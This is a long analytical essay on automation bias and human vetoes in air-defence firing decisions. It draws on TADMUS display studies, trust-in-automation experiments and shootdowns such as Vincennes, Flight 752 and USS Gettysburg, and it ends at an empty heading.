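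The Navy's TADMUS programme, set up after the Vincennes shootdown, had to deal from the start with both firing wrongly and holding fire wrongly. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, name two cases that prompted it. The captain of the Vincennes fired at a harmless aircraft. In 1987, the captain of another US warship, the Stark, did not fire on an aircraft he thought was harmless, and it attacked his ship. A display that only made captains more reluctant to shoot would have helped only in the Vincennes case.

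Hutchins and colleagues estimated that an officer with full information would use about twelve variables to judge an aircraft, and that two or three were rarely enough. Officers generally do not see an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000, but altitude is of little help between these heights. Flight 655 was in this range, at about 12,000 feet. The researchers thought the direction and rate of altitude change were more useful than a single reading, which supports showing crews whether an aircraft is climbing.

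Researchers in the programme first tested experienced naval teams on existing displays. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that people mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered descending aircraft as climbing or the reverse. They also attached past events to the wrong track and kept their first assessment of a threat after new information had arrived. Investigators have proposed the same kinds of mistake to explain the Vincennes shootdown. The tests cannot establish which of them happened in 1988, but they show that competent officers can make all of them even in a simulator.

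The new displays left the decision to the officers. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its history, so an officer could see a climb without comparing numbers from memory. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. The refined version of the displays also had an arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

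Eight expert teams, each led by a captain and a tactical action officer, tested an earlier version of the displays in simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous aircraft. Each team completed two scenarios with the displays and two without, making 32 runs in all. When teams had the displays, they identified significantly more of the important aircraft at the early and middle checks, though not at the late one. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They issued warnings and directed radar at suspicious aircraft about as often with the displays as without them.

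About a fifth of all messages were attempts to clear up uncertainty, and fewer of these concerned speed, altitude or IFF when teams had the displays. Officers with the displays also tended to refer to tracks more precisely. Their teams asked more often which track an ambiguous order meant, though this increase was not statistically significant. Asking which track was meant might have exposed a mistake over track number 4474, if the Vincennes crew made one.

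The results are encouraging for the Stark's problem. They are much weaker evidence about the Vincennes's, because the performance measures covered important contacts, defensive actions and communications but did not count harmless aircraft shot down. Officers rated the panel of evidence for and against highly as a way of avoiding such mistakes, but this was their opinion. Morrison and colleagues also could not measure each panel's effect separately.

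### Following wrong advice

Other researchers have studied machines that give people instructions rather than measurements to interpret. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. They class the Patriot shootdowns as errors of commission.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or gives wrong advice in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They asked 80 students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an aid that was usually right and others without one. The gauges were always accurate. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When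 the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

The students made a clearer mistake than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because the students had accurate contrary evidence in front of them. The crew had little such evidence and only about a minute to look for it. The experiment shows that people may neglect a good check when they have one, but not that this crew would have done so.

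Airline pilots made the same errors in a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias* (1998). When they received a false warning of an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down although their other instruments did not confirm a fire. They also tended to remember seeing signs that they had expected but that had not been there. This resembles scenario fulfillment, the 1988 inquiry's explanation for the false reports of a descent, except that the pilots' distorted memories supported a machine's wrong warning. The same distortion can evidently lead people to accept automation or to disregard it, depending on what they already expect.

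People can also transfer trust from one machine to another. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system tended to place the same level of trust in other systems. The Patriot's success against ballistic missiles may similarly have encouraged its crews to trust a different function of the same system, its identification of anti-radiation missiles.

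### Rejecting good advice

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, reports the opposite error. In three experiments, nearly 275 students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. They tended to rely on their own judgement even when an automated aid was more accurate. They said they had a higher opinion of automated aids than of human ones, but they were more likely to neglect the automated aid. The researchers suggested that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a machine's mistakes seem more serious than a person's.

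A follow-up, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), used the same kind of task. Students initially considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, students trusted it again and relied on it more, even when it was too unreliable to justify this.

In these experiments, people from the same student population could neglect an aid or rely on it too much, depending on what they had seen it do and what researchers had told them. This is evidence that trust in machines is not simply a fixed personal trait. The experiments compared groups, so they do not prove that one person will make both errors, but a case from 2003 suggests it can happen. According to Riggs's sources, officers in Echo Battery believed a false missile symbol one night and ignored 15 of them the next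 day. Their distrust was apparently correct, but they would have been just as likely to ignore a real missile among the 15.

The photograph task is a poor model of the Vincennes shootdown. Aegis did not identify Flight 655 as civilian, so the crew had no such advice to reject. The experiments on information order and displays are more relevant to that case.

### Combat identification aids

Soldiers can carry a small version of IFF. A soldier points the device at a target and sends a query, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies. If there is no reply, the device reports "unknown", which is as ambiguous as a missing IFF reply from an aircraft.

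Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands studied how people use this answer in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009). Their 24 participants decided whether to shoot at targets in a simulation, with and without an aid. Everyone used aids of different reliability, but the researchers told only half the participants how reliable each aid was. They measured reliance by how far a participant's response bias shifted between the aided and unaided conditions.

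A shift in response bias is sometimes correct. Suppose that 80 per cent of the targets an aid calls "unknown" are enemies, and that shooting a friend is as bad as sparing an enemy. The odds that an unknown target is an enemy are four to one, so a soldier should fire unless the target's appearance favours a friend by more than four to one. If only half the unknown targets are enemies, the soldier should fire only when the appearance favours an enemy. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the appearance has to favour an enemy by at least 2.5 to one, even when 80 per cent of the unknown targets are enemies.

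Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias more appropriately than those who had to work it out. Reliance on the aid was correlated with trust in it, but not with beliefs about its reliability. People could apparently have a reasonable idea of how often the aid was right and still not act on it. Each group had only 12 people, and the participants faced no danger.

The remedy is also harder to apply in a war, because the meaning of "unknown" depends on which aircraft are nearby as well as on the equipment. When almost every aircraft overhead is friendly, most of those that fail to answer will be friends with faulty or wrongly set transponders. A figure measured on a test range with equal numbers of friends and enemies would be badly misleading in those conditions.

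The same calculation applies to Patriot's missile symbols. If, as in the earlier illustration, only nine of 209 symbols had represented real missiles, the odds against any one of them being real would have been about 22 to one. If firing at a false target and failing to fire at a real missile had been equally harmful, a crew would have needed independent evidence favouring a missile by more than 22 to one before firing. The harms were not equal, since a missile with a chemical warhead could have killed many soldiers, but a crew told the odds would at least have known how far to trust the symbol.

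In *Beyond Identity*, Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) showed the aid's reliability on the display itself. People relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol combined its reliability with the target's identity than when the display separated them. They were also better at telling targets apart when reliability was shown as a mesh pattern rather than a pie chart. In a second experiment with still pictures, the mesh had this advantage only when the aid was less reliable.

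### Experiments with AI advice

In the largest experiment on military identification, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants gave an answer, saw a suggestion from a human or AI aid, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and whether the aid was described as highly tested.

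This is the clearest evidence that different people can make the two errors. But the participants had no crew, no training on a weapon and no reason to fear an attack, so the curve may have a different shape among soldiers. Knowing about AI in general also differs from knowing when a particular system fails, the kind of understanding that Patriot soldiers ranked as their most serious gap.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found much stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments with more than 500 people, participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then classified one as an enemy or a civilian and decided whether to launch a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The researchers had warned participants that the robot's advice could be wrong, yet participants reversed their decisions most of the time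 when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

Participants did not know the advice was random, so changing their minds was not always unreasonable. Someone who is unsure of a fleeting image may sensibly defer to a machine that seems likely to have seen it better. The mistake was treating the robot as a better judge than themselves without any evidence that it was.

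Medical studies have tested qualified people making familiar decisions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to about 46 per cent. Experience helped considerably, but wrong advice still misled experts who could see the scans themselves.

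A 2025 trial suggests that general training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed such training. Doctors who received some deliberately wrong advice from a language model scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those who received only correct advice. This casts some doubt on the idea that knowledge protects people, but it does not refute Horowitz and Kahn, because the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

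In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task, and measured both the wrong suggestions participants accepted and the correct ones they rejected. Attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance. Sceptics found more of the AI's mistakes and were more accurate overall, while enthusiasts accepted too many wrong suggestions. Labelling is very different from combat, and the advantage of scepticism depends on how often the machine is wrong, so the same sceptics might have done worse with an aid that almost never failed.

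Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the better judge, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So in many of these experiments, people could not reliably tell when to accept the machine's answer and when to keep their own.

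### Reducing both errors

The best evidence that people can get better at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice comes from showing them how confident the machine is in each case. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots in a flight simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and recommended a response. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change as conditions did. The second group stalled less often, were more likely to reverse a response that was not working, and judged the aid's accuracy better. Knowing the machine's confidence in each case, rather than only how much to trust it on average, can help people pick out the recommendations to question.

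Telling people how reliable the aid is overall, as Wang, Jamieson and Hollands did, is a more limited remedy. It moved people's response bias closer to the right level, which should reduce total mistakes, but it gave them no new way to recognise which "unknown" was a friend. Neyedli's mesh display did improve recognition, although not under all conditions.

Practice with known answers also helped, and it did not simply make people more suspicious. The students in the naval simulation stopped giving different ratings to the same evidence, and their expectations moved towards the true mix of aircraft. To help a real crew, the exercises would need a realistic mix, with many friendly aircraft and false tracks for every real missile.

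Exposing people to the machine's failures is a less certain remedy. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 participants to run a simulated industrial plant with a diagnostic aid, and let some of them experience rare faults during the training. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis. Checking also takes time that a Patriot crew may not have.

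In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held responsible for their accuracy. Holding the airline pilots accountable in the 1998 experiment had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. Both experiments concentrated on excessive reliance, so they don't show whether accountable people would also reject more good advice.

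Two measures led people to accept more bad advice. When Dzindolet explained to students why an aid might fail, they went back to using good aids but also used bad ones more. In Beck's experiment, people who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, probably because finding an error meant extra work. Crews could likewise accept more wrong advice to fire if every refusal led to paperwork or questioning.

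Even displaying the machine's confidence in each case would have a serious limit in air defence, because the machine has to detect when its identifications are uncertain. According to Riggs's sources, the false missile that led to the loss of the F/A-18 appeared as a highly credible track that several batteries had detected. A confidence figure based on that agreement would have been high and would have given the crew another reason to fire.

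## Later shootdowns compared with the two cases

Writers drew the contrast between wrong override and rubber-stamping from the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003, so those cases cannot be used to test it, but later accidents can. If people who supervise air defences mostly fail in one of these two ways, most later accidents should fit one of the two corresponding cells in the four-cell table. The two best-documented later cases, over Tehran in 2020 and the Red Sea in 2024, only partly fit.

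### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that US forces used. Expecting a counterattack, it put its air defences on high alert and moved missile launchers to temporary positions around Tehran, but left most of its airspace open. About four hours later, a launcher crew of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from Iran's regular military, fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. The Boeing 737 had just taken off from Tehran's international airport, and all 176 people on board died. Western analysts identified the weapon as a Tor, a short-range Russian system.

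In March 2021, Iran's accident investigators traced the shootdown to a launcher that the crew had misaligned by 105 degrees after moving it about 100 metres, according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. The operator tried to contact his command, failed, and decided to fire. An earlier Iranian report had put the misalignment at 107 degrees, as DW noted. Prothom Alo's *Iran blames bad communication, alignment for jet shootdown* adds that the crew fired both times without approval from ranking officers.

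A mobile radar measures direction relative to its own vehicle, so the crew has to tell the system which way the vehicle is facing. If that setting is wrong, every direction the system shows is off by the same angle. For example, with an error of 105 degrees, an aircraft to the south-east, at a compass bearing of 135 degrees, could appear at 240 degrees, roughly south-west. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a team of Canadian officials with access to classified intelligence similarly thought the airliner had probably seemed to approach from the direction of Iraq, although the airport was to the south-east.

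Rotating the picture does not alter an aircraft's distance, height or speed. If the operator's display gave height, he could still have seen that the object was climbing, as the Vincennes crew could in 1988. Nobody outside Iran can tell whether he checked its height, because the Iranian investigators did not explain how he was supposed to validate a target.

This case comes closest to the table's cell for a person who follows wrong output, because the operator believed a false direction. The direction was wrong because the crew had set the system up badly, so the crew and the system relied on the same bad input. According to the Iranian account, the operator, not the system, identified the airliner as hostile. The procedure required him to ask a coordination centre to verify the target and authorise the shot, and he apparently tried. His error was to fire when he got no answer. The Patriot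 crew that shot down the Tornado also had poor communication links, but its rules allowed it to fire in self-defence.

The Iranian and Canadian governments both had an interest in the results of their investigations. Iran's investigation board belonged to its civil aviation organisation, under a government ministry, and the Canadian team did not consider it independent. The Canadian team had no access to the launcher or the witnesses and relied partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and its government was seeking reparations from Iran. The points on which the two sides agree are therefore the most credible. The Canadian team accepted that the launcher had probably been misaligned and that the operator had probably misidentified the airliner. It had no information contradicting Iran's claim that the operator had fired without approval, and it found no evidence of a planned attack.

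The two sides disagree about how much these facts explain. Canada first responded that the Iranian investigators had not tried to answer the critical questions, according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). Iran International quoted Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, calling their report "a cynical attempt to hide the true reasons". The Canadian team later argued that a misaligned launcher should not have been enough to bring down an airliner, because the unit's commanders should have noticed such a large error.

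Its main evidence was the other traffic that morning. Nine flights had left the same airport before Flight 752, four of them after 04:54, when Iran says the crew moved the launcher. If the launcher was operating, those four airliners should also have appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator should have asked his command about each of them, and the answers should have exposed the mistake. Iran claims that the launcher was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, so the crew would not have seen the earlier flights. The Canadian team doubted that a crew expecting an American attack would have waited over an hour to start watching. This objection is reasonable, but it does not prove Iran's claim false.

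The lost contact with command is also unexplained. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming. It thought the communications equipment or the people handling the messages may have been overloaded, as Iranian officers had suggested. If so, the procedure included a human check, but that check could not handle the number of requests that night.

### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes. In December 2024 it was coordinating air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, were attacking ships with drones and missiles. On the night of 21–22 December the cruiser fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, one missile destroyed a jet that had been refuelling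 other aircraft, and its two crew members ejected and survived. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

The ship's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew had come under attack that night, sooner than they expected, and almost every means of telling a friendly aircraft from a missile had been unreliable at some point.

| Means of identification | Condition before the shots |
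|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults, including out-of-date replies and encrypted replies that did not appear on the display |
| Link 16, a data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours that evening |
| The ship's own radar | Coverage reduced while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| Airborne radar aircraft | Problems with its radar |
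| Knowledge of which aircraft were still flying | Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed |

*Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports from the Navy's investigation that the two jets first appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The watch team did not know that the IFF equipment was faulty. A new shift had taken over the combat information center while the jets were returning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Anyone who believed this would have read a missing IFF reply as evidence of a threat.

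Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, before the Navy published its findings. He wrote that one operator had received a correct encrypted IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. When the ship's radar picked up the jet again, someone identified it as a missile. Another operator had recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer also wrote that the ship automatically queries a target before firing and cannot shoot at one that gives the correct encrypted reply. If so, the crew could easily have taken the system's permission to fire as confirmation that the target was not friendly, when in fact its reply had not got through.

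Eyer did not name his sources. The public accounts of the investigation do not confirm his details about the two operators, but they support his general claim that software faults affected the ship's IFF. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers, and the Navy said it had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

The Gettysburg shootdown is the best test yet of Kahn and colleagues' view that the Navy and the Army each made its own kind of mistake. The cruiser had Navy staffing and a newer version of the Vincennes's combat system, but its crew's mistake was much closer to the Army's in the Tornado case. In both cases, the people deciding whether to fire did not know about an IFF fault and mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. The fault was in the aircraft in 2003 and on the ship in 2024.

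The table still does not fit exactly, because a missing reply is not a recommendation and the published accounts do not establish whether a person or the software changed the jets from "unknown" to missiles. The captain followed wrong output if the software made the change, but followed a colleague, as Rogers did on the Vincennes, if an operator made it. If Eyer's account is correct, the same crew would also belong in two cells at once, because some people on board had the right answer from their equipment while the captain was acting on a wrong one.

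Officers on the carrier could also have stopped the engagement. According to Marine Corps Times, a legal officer there noticed at 11:25 p.m. that something marked as a missile had friendly symbols, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles by 11:26, so only a very quick order could have helped the jets already under attack. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, and the published accounts do not explain why.

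An admiral from a different carrier strike group oversaw the inquiry, so it was independent of the people involved but not of the Navy. The Navy redacted many of the conclusions before publication. Its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, crew members who did not challenge one another forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group, and mentions no equipment fault.

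There is good evidence of a training problem, since the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. But better training would not have restored the missing IFF replies. In the full investigation, the investigators examined both the people and the equipment, and concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. They still judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. They compared his decision with all the information available to him, including some that neither he nor his watch team had noticed. That is a sensible standard for judging a commander, but it does little to show whether he trusted his equipment too much or too little.

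### Cases with incomplete accounts

On 25 December 2024, three days after the Gettysburg shootdown, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. A year later, Kazakhstan's investigators concluded that parts of a warhead had presumably damaged the aircraft, but they had not established where the fragments came from, according to TRT World's *Kazakhstan interim report cites possible warhead impact in AZAL plane crash* (2025). However, *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites preliminary findings that a Russian Pantsir-S air-defence system hit the aircraft near Grozny and that electronic warfare had disrupted its communications.

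Kazakhstan did not operate the weapon, and its commission includes experts from Azerbaijan, Russia and the manufacturer. This makes the inquiry more independent than Iran's, but investigators need Russian evidence to reconstruct what the crew saw. Russia and Azerbaijan have reached a settlement over the crash (Петрова, 2026, *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*), but a settlement can compensate families without establishing what was on an operator's screen. Daryo's digest of translated news, *Full Video of AZAL Plane Crash Released*, briefly mentions a 2026 statement that blamed an "unintentional action" by the Russian system. Even if the digest is accurate, that phrase could describe a person's mistake, a false classification or an automatic launch. The case cannot go in any cell until investigators publish the label the system gave the aircraft, the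 crew's decision and the mode of fire.

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM at first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested another error by a ground battery, but later reports pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot. People familiar with early information believed that this one pilot had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were reportedly entering Kuwait's airspace, according to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. By September, the US Congressional Research Service was listing the aircraft as friendly-fire losses (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*).

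Friendly fire is therefore well supported, but the identification of the shooter comes from unnamed sources. The reports do not describe the pilot's display, any IFF reply or his orders from the ground. If a fighter pilot did fire, he may have had no automated identification to accept or reject, in which case the table would not apply.

An Iranian drone attack the day before may help explain the mistake. The drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million* (2026) cites a source who thought Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when they saw the jets. If so, the missed attack may have shifted their response bias towards firing.

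The drone strike itself is not in the table because the system produced no warning for anyone to accept or reject. The Army's investigators assigned no blame and concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent investigation.

Denmark's armed forces have acknowledged a possible near miss. On 28 September 2025, soldiers protecting Ukrainian pilots at the Borris firing range shot at what they believed was a drone. Flight-tracking data showed an airliner passing at 2,800 metres. According to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, the military first said the soldiers had fired about ten minutes after the airliner passed, at an object only 150 to 200 metres up. Witnesses told Danish newspapers that the shooting had started earlier, and the defence minister demanded a new report,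 in which the military accepted that the shots might have been fired as the airliner passed. The military has not established what the soldiers were aiming at, and the reports mention no automated identification.

### What accident records leave out

None of these cases clearly involves a person wrongly overriding the system. The operator in Tehran and the crew of the Gettysburg both acted on a false picture, but these cases cannot show that excessive trust is now the more common failure. Investigators start work when a missile hits the wrong aircraft or an attack gets through. They seldom record a crew that correctly ignored a false missile warning, or one that checked a true warning and then fired.

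The balance of errors in a list of accidents depends on how often the machine is wrong as well as on how people respond to it. Suppose a system labels 10,000 tracks and gets 9,900 right. Its crew rejects 1 per cent of the correct labels and accepts half of the 100 wrong ones, which makes 99 wrong overrides and 50 wrong approvals. The crew accepted 99 per cent of the good advice and caught only half of the bad, but someone who saw only the mistakes would think its main problem was distrust of the machine.

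Flight 752 shows how hard it is to decide which departures to count. If the launcher was misaligned and its crew was watching throughout the morning, the crew fired at one of ten departing airliners. If the misalignment began with the move at 04:54 and the crew started watching immediately, they fired at one of five. On Iran's account, in which the launcher was on standby until just before take-off, Flight 752 may have been the only departure the crew had to judge. Nobody has published what the operator did about the others. He may have recognised them as airliners, received the right answer from his command, or never looked at them.

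Some correct decisions to hold fire are known because they happened close to a disaster. The captain of the USS Sides judged Flight 655 harmless, and the public learned of this because the Vincennes fired. The case of the third jet near the Gettysburg became known through the inquiry into the shots at the other two. These examples show that people sometimes hold fire correctly, but not how often they do. Successful shots are better documented, as with Patriot's nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 2003.

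Governments also choose what to publish. The US Navy released a redacted investigation, Iran released an account that its critics found incomplete, and Denmark corrected its version only after journalists and a minister challenged it. A list of public cases will therefore overrepresent countries with an active press and accidents that a government could not hide.

To estimate how often supervisors make either mistake, an armed force would have to log every track, including those nobody fired at. Each entry would need the system's label, any IFF reply, what the crew checked, what it decided and what the object turned out to be. Combat systems already record some of this when their recorders work. The object's true identity would be the hardest to obtain, because a contact that flies away unharmed often stays unidentified.

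## Arguments over whether a human veto improves firing decisions

In response to the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended that operators take a larger part in Patriot's firing decisions. This would improve the decisions only if operators can tell the system's wrong recommendations from its right ones accurately enough.

### When a veto reduces harm

Suppose a machine recommends firing at a track and a person can stop the shot. Let q be the chance that the recommendation is right, meaning the target is a real threat. The person stops a share s of the wrong recommendations and a share f of the right ones. A missed threat does harm M, and a wrongful shot does harm W.

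If nobody intervenes, every recommendation leads to a shot. With a veto, the person prevents a wrongful shot in a proportion (1 − q) × s of all cases and lets a real threat through in a proportion q × f. The veto reduces total harm only if (1 − q) × s × W is greater than q × f × M, which rearranges to:

s/f > q/(1 − q) × M/W

The ratio s/f measures how well the person tells wrong shots from right ones. Someone who stops 60 per cent of the wrong shots and 10 per cent of the right ones has a ratio of 6. The ratio needed for a veto to improve decisions rises as the machine becomes more reliable and as missed threats become more harmful.

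US Patriot units made nine correct engagements and two wrong ones in 2003, so q, the share of engagements that were correct, is 9/11 and q/(1 − q) is 4.5. If letting a missile through is as harmful as shooting down a friendly aircraft, a veto reduces harm only if s/f, the share of wrong shots it stops divided by the share of right shots it stops, is above 4.5. A crew that stopped half of the wrong shots would therefore have to stop fewer than one in nine of the right ones. If letting a missile through is ten times as harmful, s/f has to be above 45, so even a crew that stopped every wrong shot would have to stop fewer than one in 45 of the right ones.

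A supervisor with no independent information stops right and wrong recommendations equally often, so s equals f and the ratio is 1. If such a supervisor refused one recommendation in five at random, 11 recommendations like those of 2003 would lead on average to 1.8 missed missiles and 0.4 friendly aircraft saved. With these counts, the vetoes would do more harm than good. If the supervisor approved everything, s and f would both be zero and the results would be the same as the machine's own. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were close to this position, since their IFF query gave them little information that the software had not already used.

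The required ratio depends heavily on which recommendations one counts.

| Recommendations counted | Equal harm | Missed threat ten times as harmful | Wrongful shot ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 engagements, 9 right and 2 wrong | 4.5 | 45 | 0.45 |
| Tracks labelled as ballistic missiles, 9 right and 1 wrong | 9 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 209 missile symbols, 9 right and 200 wrong (illustrative) | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.0045 |

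The last row assumes 200 false missile symbols, consistent with Riggs's report of hundreds. Where the required ratio is below 1, even random refusals would reduce harm, and refusing everything would reduce it further. A crew that could not check the symbols would then do best to keep the weapon switched off, unless a missed missile was more than about 22 times as harmful as a wrongful shot.

The count of 11 shots is also a weak basis for estimating q. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48 to almost 98 per cent, so the required ratio at equal harm could be anything from about 0.9 to 43. The count also includes only shots fired, and crews may have refused other recommendations to fire. If most of the refused recommendations were wrong, the machine was right less often than 9 times in 11, and a veto was worth more.

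Few experiments show whether people can reach a ratio of 4.5. In the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists answered wrongly in 18 per cent of cases where the suggestion was correct and correctly in 46 per cent of those where it was wrong, which implies a ratio of at least 2.6. Reading scans differs from air defence, but the result suggests that even experts in their own field might not tell right suggestions from wrong ones well enough to improve on a machine that is right nine times out of 11.

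### Delay, waiting and Aegis

The calculation assumes that a decision takes no time. In practice, a crew that stops to check may launch too late to hit a real missile. Suppose a crew refuses 80 per cent of wrong recommendations to fire and 5 per cent of right ones, a ratio of 16 to 1. If the delay also lets through 15 per cent of the real threats the crew does agree to fire at, about 19 per cent get through in all. The ratio falls to about 4.2 to 1, and the veto no longer helps if the two kinds of error do equal harm.

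Waiting can also make a veto more useful, as it probably would have in the Tornado shootdown. Operators who wait can still shoot later, so a pause does less harm than a final refusal if enough time remains. The calculation allows only shooting or refusing, so it undervalues the veto when there is time to wait.

It also treats s and f as fixed. But if Hawley is right that a reliable machine's mistakes are harder to notice, people may catch a smaller share of them as the ratio they need goes up.

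The calculation does not apply to the Vincennes, because Aegis did not recommend firing. The crew had nothing to veto, so q is undefined. They did the opposite of vetoing, by firing although the data suggested a harmless aircraft.

### Firing against the data

Let h be the chance that an aircraft is hostile even though the data suggest otherwise. The person fires at a share a of the hostile aircraft and a share b of the harmless ones. Firing against the data reduces harm only if:

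a/b > (1 − h)/h × W/M

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. Suppose that, during a battle at sea, one in 20 aircraft leaving a nearby airfield is about to attack. Attackers ignore radio warnings 90 per cent of the time and airliners 30 per cent of the time. An unanswered warning triples the odds of an attack from 1:19 to 3:19, which is a probability of about 14 per cent.

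Altitude reports change the estimate. If 80 per cent of attackers would be descending at this point and the rest climbing, but only 2 per cent of airliners would be descending so soon after take-off, the chance of an attack rises to 86 per cent for a descending aircraft and falls to 3.1 per cent for a climbing one. The captain of the Vincennes heard that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's tapes show that it was climbing. On these numbers, someone who believed the report would have had good reason to fire, while someone who had seen the true altitude would have needed a ratio of about 31 at equal harm. At that ratio, a crew that fired at 90 per cent of real attackers would have to limit its fire to fewer than 3 per cent of harmless aircraft.

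According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), naval practice had for years been that an aircraft had to prove it was friendly, and one that failed to do so would almost certainly be considered hostile. This rule makes some sense in a battle with few civilian aircraft nearby. Close to an international airport, the rule encourages a crew to treat silence as strong evidence of an attack, when it is often weak evidence. But a crew that always waited for proof of hostility would repeat the Stark captain's mistake.

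### Whether Aegis would have fired by itself

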